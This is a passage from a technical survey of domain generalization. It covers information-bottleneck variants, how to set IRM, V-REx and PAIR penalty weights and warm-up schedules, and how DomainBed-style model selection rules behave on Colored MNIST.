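1. An encoder outputs the mean and covariance of a normal distribution for each input and draws $Z$ from it. The distance of this distribution from a fixed one bounds $I(X;Z)$. Because the encoder adds noise, shrinking the features does not by itself evade the penalty.
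2. One classifier predicts the label from $Z$.
3. A second classifier predicts the label from $Z$ and the environment. The amount by which its loss is lower than the first classifier's estimates $I(Y;E\mid Z)$.

IIB needs no gradient penalty, and its classifier can be nonlinear. On CS-CMNIST, Li and colleagues report 74.2% accuracy for IIB (standard deviation 4.8 points) and 71.8% for IB-IRM. On CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured lines that correlate with the class, IIB reached 71.0%, IB-ERM 69.7%, ERM 65.6% and IRM 42.7%.

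The CS-CMNIST comparison is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues report 11.2% for ERM and 58.5% for IB-ERM, while Ahuja and colleagues measured 60.3% and 71.8%. Li and colleagues also list the same test scores, 69.52% on one dataset and 66.93% on the other, for both versions of IIB that lack one of the two penalties. This is presumably a mistake, so we cannot tell from these scores which penalty matters.

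Too much compression destroys useful information. On a version of MNIST whose environments are rotation angles, accuracy with $\lambda=100$ and a linear classifier fell from 95.1% to 61.1% when the bottleneck weight $\lambda_{\text{IB}}$ increased from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$.

### When compression discards the invariant feature

The bottleneck works if the spurious feature adds information to the invariant one. If the spurious feature is simpler and predicts the training labels perfectly, minimizing entropy selects it instead. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) constructs two such cases.

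In their first example, the invariant feature is a noisy copy of the spurious one. The spurious feature is −2 in the first training environment and 2 in the second, and the invariant feature differs from it by plus or minus one. The label is the sign of the invariant feature, so each environment contains a single class. The spurious feature predicts the label perfectly and has zero entropy within each environment, so the bottleneck selects a rule that uses it. At test time the spurious feature is always 1 and the invariant feature is −1 or 3, and this rule is wrong half the time. The earlier proof fails here because the noise is now in the invariant feature, so dropping the noise means dropping that feature.

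In the second example, the invariant feature has six equally likely values and an entropy of 2.58 bits. The spurious feature has an entropy of 1 bit. It equals ±1 in one environment and ±0.5 in the other, and its sign always matches the label. IB-IRM picks the spurious feature because its entropy is lower, then errs on every test example because the sign reverses. Deng and Jia prove that ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail, for any $r_{\text{th}}$, when a linear boundary on the spurious features separates the classes across all training environments and these features have the lower entropy in each. They argue that such separation is common in images, because a separating boundary probably exists when there are many spurious dimensions and few environments. V-REx doesn't penalize such a rule either, because its risk is zero in every training environment and so has no variance.

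Their remedy, CSIB, asks a person for additional labels:

1. Run IB-ERM and split the input into the part that the representation uses and the part that it ignores.
2. Take one example, set the used part to a large negative value in one copy and a large positive value in another, and keep the rest unchanged.
3. Ask a person to label both copies.
4. If the labels agree, the used part is spurious. Remove it from the data and start again. If they differ, keep the model.

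The method works with a single environment and replaces overlap with a weaker condition, that the best classifiers on the training values of the invariant features remain best at test time. On a linear problem with a low-entropy spurious feature and three environments, the test error was 0.50 for IB-ERM, 0.40 for ERM, 0.33 for IB-IRM and 0.00 for CSIB, so the bottleneck without invariance did worse than ERM. On Colored MNIST, accuracy was 60.0% for CSIB, 43.8% for IB-IRM and 20.4% for IRM. IRM's figure is far below what others measured, so the comparison is weak evidence of the size of the gain. Outside such constructed data, a person may also find it hard to label an image in which one learned feature has been pushed to an extreme.

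Other replies change the quantity to compress or add an invariance term. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) points out that colour has lower entropy than digit shape in Colored MNIST, so compression alone may favour colour. It therefore adds the penalty on $I(Y;E\mid Z)$ that IIB also uses. This penalty discourages reliance on colour because the relation between colour and label varies between the training environments. It cannot rule out the spurious feature in Deng and Jia's examples, because the sign of that feature matches the label in both training environments.

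*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) likewise objects that minimizing $I(X;Z)$ does not separate what matters for the label from cues specific to an environment. It instead minimizes $I(X;Z\mid Y)$, the information that $Z$ carries about the input beyond the label. In the two-dimensional example, this is 0 for the invariant bit and 0.47 bits for both bits, so minimizing it correctly selects the invariant bit. In the two-bit example, it is 0.61 bits for colour and 0.81 for shape, because colour matches the training label more often, and the criterion favours colour more strongly than plain entropy does. The paper assumes that $P(Y\mid X)$ is fixed, which rules out the two-bit example, so a user should check for concept shift before adopting this version.

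Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* They show that a model can be optimal in every environment only if it is optimal in all the training environments and its representation keeps all the information about the invariant features. A bottleneck can make a model violate the second condition. If a cow's horns and its outline both predict the label perfectly in training, the smallest representation keeps only one of them. If it keeps the horns, the model fails on a cow whose horns are out of the picture.

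Vuong and colleagues argue that existing methods often fail to beat ERM because they pursue conditions sufficient for generalization but may violate these two necessary ones. One sufficient condition is that the training environments together cover every combination of invariant and spurious features. A model that is optimal in every training environment then generalizes without a bottleneck, but nobody can verify this coverage with few environments. Vuong and colleagues argue that ensembles, which combine several separately trained models, encourage models to meet the necessary conditions. They also propose a method that aligns representations within subspaces without violating those conditions.

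## Setting penalty weights and schedules when objectives conflict

Every penalty described so far needs a weight λ, and a value that works for Colored MNIST can be far too large for PACS. Xie and colleagues measured worst-domain accuracy on PACS, and the table gives the average over the four choices of left-out domain. ERM reached 86.2% on the same measure.

| λ | IRM | V-REx | RVP |
|---|---|---|---|
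| 1 | 86.5% | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| 10 | 79.3% | 86.0% | 87.0% |
| 100 | 70.7% | 84.3% | 83.5% |

IRM scored 16 points lower at the largest penalty weight than at the smallest, and no weight raised any method more than a point above ERM. But on Colored MNIST, models trained with small weights still rely on the colour shortcut.

### Opposing gradients

The difficulty comes from the form of the objective. At a minimum of $\bar R+\lambda\Omega$, the two gradients cancel:

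$$\nabla\bar R(\theta)=-\lambda\,\nabla\Omega(\theta).$$

At a stationary point of the penalized objective, the gradients of the mean training risk and the penalty point in opposite directions unless both are zero, so any small step that lowers the penalty raises the mean training risk. In the two-bit example, switching from colour to shape raises the mean training error from 0.15 to 0.25. The weight λ determines how much extra training error is allowed in exchange for a smaller penalty. If λ is too low, the model keeps using the shortcut. If it is too high, the easiest way to lower the penalty may be to make uninformative predictions.

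Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, measured the conflict on Colored MNIST by computing the cosine similarity between the gradients of the ERM loss and each of several penalties, including IRMv1, V-REx, IGA and Fishr, over the 50 epochs after ERM warm-up. The similarity tended to be low for all of the penalties across a wide range of penalty weights.

A penalty weight that works on one dataset may not work on another, because the size of the penalty depends on how much the training environments differ. With colour error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the shape rule has a lower V-REx objective than the colour rule once λ exceeds 40. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.12, the variance of the colour rule's risks is 25 times smaller, and the threshold rises to 1,400. Chen and colleagues saw the effect in trained networks, where the accuracy of V-REx fell more sharply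 than that of IRMv1 as they moved the second environment's colour error rate towards the first's. They attribute this to the vanishing gradient of the variance.

### How a shortcut fades as the weight grows

The effect of raising λ depends on the penalty. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse a model in which each feature reaches the output through two weights in sequence, representing the feature extractor and the classifier. The product of these weights is the feature's loading, which measures how strongly the prediction depends on that feature. They apply the mathematics that physicists use to describe how magnets lose their magnetization as the temperature rises.

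V-REx and Fishr shrink a shortcut gradually and never remove it at a finite weight. The colour bit alone shows why. With half the squared error as the loss, a model that predicts $vX_2$ has a V-REx penalty of $0.01v^2$ in the two training environments, and the best loading is

$$v=\frac{0.7}{1+0.02\lambda}.$$

This is 0.70 at λ = 0, 0.35 at λ = 50 and 0.06 at λ = 500.

Other penalties act on the features before the classifier, such as those that match the average features of the environments. They remove a feature completely at a finite weight,

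$$\lambda_c=\frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{\gamma},$$

where $a$ is the feature's correlation with the label, $\gamma$ measures how much the feature varies between environments, and $\mu$ is the weight decay. Suppose $\mu=0.1$, the shortcut has $a=0.7$ and $\gamma=0.5$, and the stable feature has $a=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.02$. The shortcut disappears at λ = 9.6 and the stable feature at λ = 120, so any weight in between gives the desired model. If the stable feature had $\gamma=0.3$, it would disappear first, at λ = 8, and no weight would work.

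The IRMv1 solution can change abruptly as λ increases. For the colour bit alone, the penalty averages $v^2\big[(v-0.7)^2+0.01\big]$ over the two environments. This is zero at $v=0$, rises to 0.016 near $v=0.37$ and falls to 0.005 near $v=0.69$, where the model is only slightly miscalibrated in each environment. The minimum of the full objective therefore stays near $v=0.69$ until λ reaches about 50, then jumps to $v\approx0.015$. The hump between these two points may also keep a training run on the side where it starts.

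Wang and colleagues checked the predicted behaviours in small linear and ReLU networks and in a task built from MNIST. Fishr and V-REx shrank the shortcut gradually, IRM's path was not monotonic, and group DRO left part of the shortcut in place at every strength. With 256 examples per environment, the penalties damaged the stable features at lower weights than with 8,192. The weights at which the changes occurred varied between networks, so the theory predicts the shape of the path but not which λ to use for a real model.

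### Warm-up, jump and reset

The usual schedule is to train with plain ERM for a while and then raise λ in a single step. In the Colored MNIST settings tuned for IRM, this step comes at epoch 190 of 501. In experiments by Eastwood and colleagues, V-REx and IRM both did far worse without this ERM warm-up.

A model with only the shape bit shows one reason. If it predicts $wX_1$, the IRMv1 objective with half the squared error is

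$$\tfrac12-\tfrac12w+\tfrac12w^2+\lambda\big(w^2-\tfrac12w\big)^2.$$

The best weight is 0.5, where the penalty is zero. But the penalty is also zero at $w=0$, and it discourages small positive weights. For any λ above 16, gradient descent starting from zero gets stuck before reaching 0.5, at $w\approx0.01$ when λ = 100. The model has then learned almost nothing, even though shape is perfectly invariant. If ERM first brings $w$ to 0.5, the risk and the penalty both have zero gradient there, so switching on the penalty at any strength does not change the weight.

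V-REx has no such trap in this model, since shape has equal risks across environments at every $w$. Its failure without warm-up probably has more to do with the order in which the network learns features. Colour is easier to extract than digit shape, so the network may have learned only colour when the penalty starts. It can then lower the variance most quickly by making its output constant.

If the warm-up is too long, the network can fit every training example, which leaves V-REx and IRMv1 nothing to penalize and group DRO little to improve. The warm-up should therefore last long enough for the network to learn the useful features but end before it memorizes individual examples.

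When the penalty weight λ jumps above 1, many implementations divide the whole objective by λ to keep the gradients at a reasonable size. The Colored MNIST settings use λ = 91,000, so after the division the penalty has weight 1 and the mean risk has weight 0.000011. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as dividing the learning rate by λ.

The second is to reset the optimizer. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. If the gradients suddenly become much larger, the average lags behind, and at Adam's standard settings the steps grow to more than six times their normal length within about a dozen updates. If the gradients become much smaller, as they can after the division by λ, the old average keeps the steps too short for hundreds of updates, and a full-batch run on Colored MNIST has only about 300 updates left. Chen and colleagues found that clearing Adam's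 history after the warm-up improved IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, while V-REx did not need it.

Chen and colleagues trained IRMv1 with six warm-up lengths from 0 to 250 epochs and five penalty weights from 10 to 100,000. Test accuracy depended heavily on both settings, and even more so on a modified Colored MNIST with error rates for which Kamath and colleagues had shown that IRMv1 fails. Chen and colleagues cite related work from 2022 by Jianyu Zhang, David Lopez-Paz and Léon Bottou, who found that the performance of these penalty methods depends largely on the number of pretraining epochs and proposed building a diverse set of features before the penalty starts.

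### Starting from the right answer

In another test, Chen and colleagues examined whether a penalty can keep the invariant predictor, separately from whether it can find it. They first trained a network with ERM on greyscale digits, so that it used shape before any penalty was applied. They then continued training on coloured digits with each penalty at a weight of 100,000.

V-REx kept the invariant solution on all three versions of Colored MNIST in this test. IRMv1 and the fixed-weight combination of IRMv1 and V-REx both lost it on the version with 10% label noise, and IGA lost it on every version. According to Chen and colleagues, V-REx succeeded because a shape predictor's risks are already equal across environments, so the gradient of their variance is nearly zero. V-REx may therefore preserve a good starting point but be unable to find one. IGA's failure is consistent with the linear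 two-bit calculation, where its penalty is zero only when the shape weight is four times too large.

### What a weighted sum can miss

Some good models are out of reach for any fixed λ. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, and the objective values of all Pareto-optimal models form the Pareto front. Suppose training could produce three models:

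| Model | Mean risk | Penalty | Mean risk + λ × penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 + 0.10λ |
| B | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.22 + 0.04λ |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

All three models are Pareto optimal, since each has a lower risk but a higher penalty than the next. B never has the lowest sum, because it beats C only if λ is below 0.75 and beats A only if λ is above 1.17. As λ rises past 1, the model with the lowest sum changes from A to C.

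On a plot of penalty against risk, B lies above the straight line from A to C. Minimizing a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line towards the origin until it last touches the set of models, and the line passes B before it reaches the last of A and C. Points like B form the non-convex part of the front. If the model someone wants lies there, a finer grid of weights will not find it, although gradient descent may still stop near it by chance.

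### A failure of IRMv1 that no weight can repair

The problem is worse when the desired model is not on the Pareto front. In Chen and colleagues' example, shape does not match the label in 10% of cases, and colour does not match it in 11% of cases in one training environment and 40% in the other.

By symmetry, a predictor is described by two numbers. Let $a$ be its output when both bits are +1, and $b$ its output when shape is +1 and colour is −1. The other two outputs are $-a$ and $-b$. With half the squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment with colour error rate $\beta$ if

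$$a^2(0.9-0.8\beta)+b^2(0.1+0.8\beta)=a(0.9-\beta)+b(\beta-0.1).$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$. If the equation holds in two environments, it holds for every $\beta$, and subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves

$$(b-a)\big[0.8(a+b)-1\big]=0.$$

So either $a=b$, and the predictor ignores colour, or $a+b=1.25$. The first case gives the constant zero predictor and the shape predictor with $a=b=0.8$. The second gives two predictors that use colour, the better of which has $a=0.956$ and $b=0.294$. These solutions are the same for any pair of training environments, which is why Kamath and colleagues could show that even infinitely many environments may not help.

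| Predictor | Loss, β = 0.11 | Loss, β = 0.4 | Mean | Variance | Loss, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.180 |
| Uses colour (0.956, 0.294) | 0.121 | 0.217 | 0.169 | 0.0023 | 0.382 |

The colour predictor and the shape predictor both have an IRMv1 penalty of exactly zero, but the colour predictor has lower mean risk. No weight, schedule or optimizer that uses only these two objectives will therefore favour the shape predictor.

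The shape predictor has a lower variance of risks than the other predictor, and once V-REx joins the objectives, nothing dominates it any more. Among the predictors with zero IRMv1 penalty, shape has the lowest combined objective when the weight on the variance exceeds 4.8. Chen and colleagues call the combination of IRMv1 and V-REx IRMX. They prove that in two-bit problems with a fixed shape error rate, the predictors that satisfy both the IRMv1 and V-REx conditions are the ones that satisfy IRM's original constraint.

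V-REx alone would also select shape here if its weight were large enough. Chen and colleagues keep IRMv1 because its gradient remains useful in practice when the environments are similar and the variance is close to zero. The proof also relies on equal shape noise in every environment, so IRMX has the same weakness as V-REx when the noise is unequal.

### PAIR

IRMX has two penalty weights to set instead of one, and its Pareto front is more likely to be non-convex. Chen and colleagues propose Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization (PAIR), which replaces the fixed weights with weights that an algorithm recomputes at every step. The user supplies a preference vector $p$, with one number for each objective. PAIR aims for a Pareto-optimal model at which all the products $p_iL_i$ are equal, where $L_i$ is the value of objective $i$, so an objective with a larger preference must have a smaller value.

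Training has two phases. The descent phase is an ordinary ERM warm-up. The balance phase repeats four steps:

1. Compute the three objectives (mean risk, IRMv1 penalty and variance of the risks) and their gradients.
2. Multiply each objective by its preference and measure how far the products are from equality.
3. Solve a small linear program for three non-negative weights that sum to one. The combined step should bring the products closer to equality without raising the objective whose product is currently the largest.
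4. Update the model with the weighted sum of the gradients.

Chen and colleagues use the preference vector $(1,10^{10},10^{12})$ in most of their experiments, in the order ERM, IRMv1 and V-REx. If the mean risk is 0.5, making the three objectives equal after multiplying each by its preference would require an IRMv1 penalty of $5\times10^{-11}$ and a variance of $5\times10^{-13}$. No real dataset allows this, because sampling noise alone makes the measured variance far larger. The vector therefore makes the algorithm push both penalties as low as possible while limiting the harm to the mean risk. V-REx gets the highest preference because it is the easier penalty to minimize.

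Computing three gradients for every parameter of a large network takes a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues used only the gradients of the final classifier to choose the objective weights. On Colored MNIST this did as well as using the whole network. For two of their larger datasets, they froze the feature extractor after the descent phase. They also switched from Adam to gradient descent with momentum for the balance phase, since Adam rescales the direction that the linear program gives.

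With small batches, squaring the noisy gradient overestimates the IRMv1 penalty. A common fix is to multiply the gradients of two independent half-batches instead. The product is correct on average but can be negative, and PAIR's solver accepts only non-negative objectives. Chen and colleagues therefore add a constant or rescale the negative values, but concede that neither is rigorous.

### How much PAIR gains

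The table gives test accuracy over ten runs. The modified dataset has 10% label noise and colour error rates of 0.2 and 0.25 in training. The greyscale network shows the accuracy a model can reach without access to colour.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| IRMX, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
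| PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Greyscale network | 72.2% | 86.5% |

PAIR beats IRMv1 by 7 points on the modified version, where IRMv1 should struggle in theory. Its advantage over V-REx is only 0.6 and 0.8 points on the two datasets, and the reported uncertainty of each figure is 0.7 to 1.3 points. When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on other hardware, the advantage was 0.3 points on both datasets. Adding a second penalty with fixed weights, as IRMX does, gave worse results than V-REx alone on both.

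The case for PAIR rests more on saving tuning effort. Chen and colleagues tried 294 combinations for IRMX, covering seven values for each of its two weights and six warm-up lengths, and the best result at each warm-up length did not exceed PAIR's. PAIR was also fairly insensitive to the preference vector when they fixed the learning rate and set the warm-up to 150 epochs. But V-REx alone came within a point of PAIR after a search of only 30 combinations, and all these searches chose settings by accuracy on data from the test environment. PAIR helped more with weaker penalties. For example, IRMv1 combined with the information bottleneck averaged 65.9% over the two datasets with fixed weights and 72.2% with PAIR.

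PAIR has a clearer lead on a regression task. The target is $\sin(X_1)+1$, and a second input $X_2$ is irrelevant but varies together with $X_1$ in the training data. When the inputs in each of the two environments were normally distributed, the predictions of IRMv1, V-REx and IRMX depended on $X_2$, but PAIR's hardly did. Chen and colleagues show the models with the lowest error over the whole input range, including regions without training data, so this test does not show whether a user could have picked those models either. PAIR's gains on the larger WILDS datasets were mixed.

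### Constraints in place of a fixed weight

Another approach is to choose how much disagreement between environments to tolerate and let training find the weight:

$$\min_\theta\bar R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Omega(\theta)\le\epsilon.$$

The standard primal-dual algorithm alternates between two updates. The primal step lowers $\bar R+\lambda\Omega$ for the current λ. The dual step then adjusts the weight,

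$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(\Omega-\epsilon)\big),$$

with a step size $\rho$. The weight grows while the penalty exceeds the tolerance and shrinks once it falls below.

A tolerance is easier to interpret than a weight. For V-REx in the two-bit example, $\epsilon=0.0001$ allows the two training error rates to differ by two percentage points. A rule that mixes colour and shape meets this limit if it follows shape 80% of the time, which is the mixture obtained with λ = 100. However, a tolerance does not transfer between datasets either, because with colour error rates of 0.1 and 0.12, the pure colour rule already meets the same limit. The algorithm also handles dents in the front poorly. With a tolerance of 0.05, model B in the earlier table is the correct choice, but λ would rise until training switched from A to C, then fall until it switched back.

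*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) applies a primal-dual scheme to a version of IRM whose penalty measures total variation, which sums absolute changes instead of squared ones. The primal step lowers the entire objective to learn invariant features. The dual step strengthens the penalty to interfere with spurious features, so the weight is trained adversarially and not adjusted to meet a user-set tolerance.

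Large networks can satisfy the penalty by overfitting, and other work tries to prevent this. According to Chen and colleagues, Lin and colleagues found in 2022 that IRM easily overfits and learns unintended features in large networks. Lin and colleagues' Bayesian version of IRM averages the penalty over a distribution of plausible classifiers, which makes it harder for one overfitted classifier to bring the penalty to zero. Also in 2022, Zhou and colleagues limited how many of the network's weights can be active so that it could memorize less. Both methods still require choosing λ.

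*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) likewise argues that IRMv1 depends on diverse training environments, especially in overparameterized networks. It applies the idea behind MM-REx to the IRMv1 penalty. Unlike the risks, the squared gradient in IRMv1 is not linear in the data distribution, so the paper first rewrites the penalty in a form that allows extrapolation and obtains two new penalty terms.

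### A tuning procedure

The results above suggest trying V-REx first when using a single penalty, because it takes little computation and did nearly as well as PAIR on Colored MNIST.

1. Train with ERM and record the risk in each environment, on both training and held-out data. Save the network at three points: early, when held-out accuracy levels off, and shortly afterwards.
2. At each saved point, compute the penalty on large held-out samples, so that noise does not inflate it. The ratio of mean risk to penalty gives a starting scale for λ. For the colour rule in the two-bit example it is 0.15/0.0025 = 60, in the middle of the range where V-REx moves from colour to shape.
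3. From each saved point, continue training with five weights from a hundredth to a hundred times this scale, and with λ = 0 as a control. Use several random seeds.
4. At the switch, divide the objective by λ if it is above 1 and reset Adam. If the risks still jump, raise λ over a few hundred steps.
5. If the results change abruptly between neighbouring weights, search more finely there, or try PAIR or a constraint.
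6. Choose among the runs by a rule fixed in advance that uses no data from the test environment.

For the feature-matching penalties, Wang and colleagues found that training slows near the penalty weight at which a feature disappears. A short run can make a shortcut look more persistent than it is, so it is worth training longer before ruling out a weight near this threshold.

Most failures are visible in the training curves if one plots each environment's risk separately. The sign of reversal in the fourth row is easy to miss because the gap between the risks may be small.

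| What the curves show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| After the jump, all risks rise to the value for guessing (0.69 for log loss with two classes) and stay there | λ too high, or warm-up too short | Later start, smaller λ, gradual increase |
| The gap between the risks hardly changes after the jump | λ too low, or Adam's history not reset | Reset, then larger λ |
| The penalty is already near zero before the jump and training accuracy is near 100% | The network has memorized the training data | Earlier start, stronger weight decay, smaller network |
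| The environment with the lowest risk under ERM now has the highest | The model predicts the opposite of the shortcut | Smaller λ |
| The risks cross back and forth | Steps too large, or batches too small | Lower learning rate, larger batches |
| Runs with different seeds end in very different places | Several solutions with similar objectives | More seeds, different warm-up length |

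## Selecting a model without data from the test environment

Tuning a penalty produces dozens of trained models, and researchers must choose one. In ordinary machine learning, they usually choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data that resemble the data it will be used on, but domain generalization has no such data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing the settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. Its benchmark, DomainBed, compares three selection rules.

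### The three rules

DomainBed holds out one environment for testing, sets aside 20% of the data in every environment for selection, and trains each method with 20 randomly drawn settings. It then applies one of these rules:

- Training-domain validation pools the set-aside data of the training environments and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains one model per training environment, each time without that environment, and measures the model's accuracy on the environment it missed. The settings with the best average are then used to train a final model on all the training environments.
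- Test-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test environment.

Of these methods, only training-domain validation and leaving one environment out are legitimate when the test environment is unknown. Training-domain validation assumes that the test data resemble the training data, so it favours any feature that predicts well in training. Leaving one environment out assumes that the training and test environments come from the same wider population, and it favours settings that work well on the omitted environment after training on the others.

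Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call test-domain validation an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They allow one look at the test data per hyperparameter setting and no early stopping, because with unlimited access one could train on the test data. With this limit, the resulting scores can be too low as well as too high. The oracle also selects for test accuracy, whether or not the model is invariant. In the two-bit example, the rule "predict the opposite of the colour bit" is right 90% of the time at test and the shape rule 75%, so the oracle would select the first if any run had learned it.

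### Colored MNIST under each rule

DomainBed holds out each of Colored MNIST's three environments in turn and averages the three test accuracies, so the average includes the two environments where colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time. The table combines the original DomainBed results with a later run by Ramé and colleagues.

| Selection rule | Source | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | V-REx | Fishr |
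|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 52.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% | not run | not run |
| Training-domain | Ramé and colleagues | 51.5% | 52.1% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Leave one out | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 34.2% | 32.2% | 36.3% | not run | not run |
| Test-domain | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 58.5% | 61.2% | 70.2% | not run | not run |
| Test-domain | Ramé and colleagues | 57.8% | 61.1% | 67.7% | 67.0% | 68.8% |

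V-REx scored 52.1% in a separate run with training-domain selection. The methods are therefore indistinguishable under that rule, but with test-domain selection the three penalties score 9 to 11 points higher than ERM.

Almost all of the difference comes from the environment where colour is reversed. When Ramé and colleagues held it out, changing the selection rule raised the accuracy of ERM from 10.0% to 28.7%, of V-REx from 10.2% to 55.2% and of Fishr from 10.1% to 58.9%. ERM has no penalty, so its gain of 19 points comes from the choice of settings alone. The rule hardly matters when either of the other two environments is held out, because the reversed environment is then in the training data, colour is useless on average, and even ERM learns shape. A method that follows colour in the reversed environment averages 53.3% if it reaches the ideal 75% in the other two, so scores near 52%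 are close to the maximum for such a method.

### Why validation data favour the shortcut

The validation data come from the training environments, so colour predicts their labels too. In the two-bit example, a V-REx run that has switched to using shape is ten percentage points less accurate on these data than a run that still uses colour. Training-domain validation therefore picks a run whose $\lambda$ was too small for the penalty to have an effect, and more validation data would only make this choice more certain.

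*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) likewise attributes many methods' low DomainBed scores to spurious correlations in the validation set, and reports that checkpoints with high validation accuracy often do badly at test time. Ramé and colleagues add that many different models can do equally well on held-out training data but very differently elsewhere, and that selecting models by their accuracy on this data tends to favour weak penalties.

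Leaving one environment out does not help if there are only two training environments. Each model then trains on a single environment, where the penalties of V-REx and Fishr are zero by definition, so the held-out score cannot be used to choose $\lambda$. With $\beta_e=0.1$ and $0.2$, a model trained on either environment learns colour and does well on the other environment.

The low scores in the table probably have another cause, which is that the procedure can favour settings that prevent learning. Suppose the training environments are the one with 80% agreement and the reversed one. A model trained on the first follows colour and is right 10% of the time on the second. A model trained on the second learns the opposite rule and is right 20% of the time on the first. A network that has learned nothing is right 50% of the time on both, so it scores higher. Guessing in two test environments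 and following colour in the third gives an average of 36.7%, close to the measured 34.2% for ERM and 36.3% for IRM.

The rule can work with three training environments. Suppose we add a training environment with $\beta_e=0.35$ to the two-bit example and compare ERM with V-REx at $\lambda=100$. V-REx chooses shape every time.

| Environment left out | ERM learns | ERM, accuracy there | V-REx, accuracy there |
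|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | Shape | 75% | 75% |
| β = 0.2 | Colour | 80% | 75% |
| β = 0.35 | Colour | 65% | 75% |
| Average | | 73.3% | 75% |

Leave-one-environment-out validation selects V-REx, which has 75% accuracy in the test environment ($\beta_e=0.9$). Training-domain validation selects ERM, which learns to predict from colour when trained on all three environments and has 78.3% accuracy in validation but 10% at test. V-REx leads ERM by only 1.7 points in leave-one-environment-out validation, and it would have no lead without the environment at $\beta_e=0.35$.

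### Selecting by the penalty itself

If accuracy on training environments favours the shortcut, the value of the penalty might be a better guide. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the PAIR optimizer, also proposed a selection rule, PAIR-s, which uses no test data:

1. For every logged step of every run, combine the mean risk and the penalties into one score, weighted by the preference for each objective. The preferences come from the sizes of the losses in earlier runs, with the penalties' share raised a hundredfold.
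2. Ignore the first steps, since an untrained network can have a very small penalty.
3. Keep the step with the best score in each run.
4. Discard the runs whose validation accuracy lies below a bar, set at a chosen fraction of the distance from the lowest accuracy to the highest.
5. Pick the run with the best score among the rest.

The published algorithm maximizes a weighted sum of losses, which would favour bad models. The losses presumably enter with a minus sign, but anyone who implements the algorithm should check this.

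Chen and colleagues applied the rule to several methods on DomainBed's Colored MNIST. Each column shows test accuracy for a different rate of agreement between colour and label in the held-out environment.

| Method | Selection | 90% | 80% | 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Validation accuracy | 72.6% | 73.1% | 9.9% | 51.9% |
| Group DRO | PAIR-s | 72.7% | 73.2% | 13.0% | 53.0% |
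| IRMv1 | Validation accuracy | 72.3% | 72.6% | 9.9% | 51.6% |
| IRMv1 | PAIR-s | 67.4% | 64.8% | 24.2% | 52.1% |
| Fishr | Validation accuracy | 72.2% | 73.1% | 9.9% | 51.7% |
| Fishr | PAIR-s | 69.1% | 70.9% | 22.6% | 54.2% |

In the reversed environment, accuracy rose by 14.3 points for IRMv1 and 12.7 for Fishr. IRMv1 lost almost as much in the other two environments, so its average barely changed. On PACS and Terra Incognita, the gains in the worst environment were between 0 and 3.1 points.

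Shape alone would give 75% in the reversed environment, and guessing would give 50%. An accuracy of 23% or 24% is consistent with about one selected model in five using shape and the others using colour. One reason for the low accuracy is that the accuracy bar in step 4 still favours colour. If the runs range from 50% (guessing) to 85% (colour), a shape model with 75% passes only if the bar is less than 71% of the way from the lowest accuracy to the highest. If the shape model has the lowest accuracy of all the runs, any bar above the minimum excludes it. Removing the bar would not help, because a model that guesses would then be selected for having the lowest penalty.

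Another reason is that the score is noisy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it uses losses from small batches, whose variance can change the ranking, and suggest using more computation to get better estimates. A selection rule is also limited to the models that the search produced. Even when test data guided the choice, Fishr stayed below 60% in this environment.

### Calibration across environments

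Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can also guide selection. Wald and colleagues proposed in 2021 to choose the model with the lowest average calibration error over the training environments, among those whose validation accuracy exceeds a threshold, according to *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

The two-bit example shows why selecting a model by its calibration error might work. Suppose one model follows colour with 85% confidence and another follows shape with 75% confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. But colour is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, so the first model is off by five points in each, while the second is calibrated in both. The calibration error therefore has to be computed separately for each environment. The accuracy threshold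 also has to admit a model that is ten points less accurate than the best one. Under unequal label noise, this rule has the same weakness as V-REx, because the invariant feature is then miscalibrated too.

Liu and colleagues tested a stricter version. In each training run, they considered only checkpoints with validation accuracy within half a point of the best, and chose the one with the best combination of log loss and calibration error. They trained ERM, group DRO, IRM, V-REx and CORAL on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, 540 runs in all, and used PACS to develop the rule. On the other two datasets, the rule slightly improved calibration and log loss. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on average (95% interval −0.1 to 0.5).

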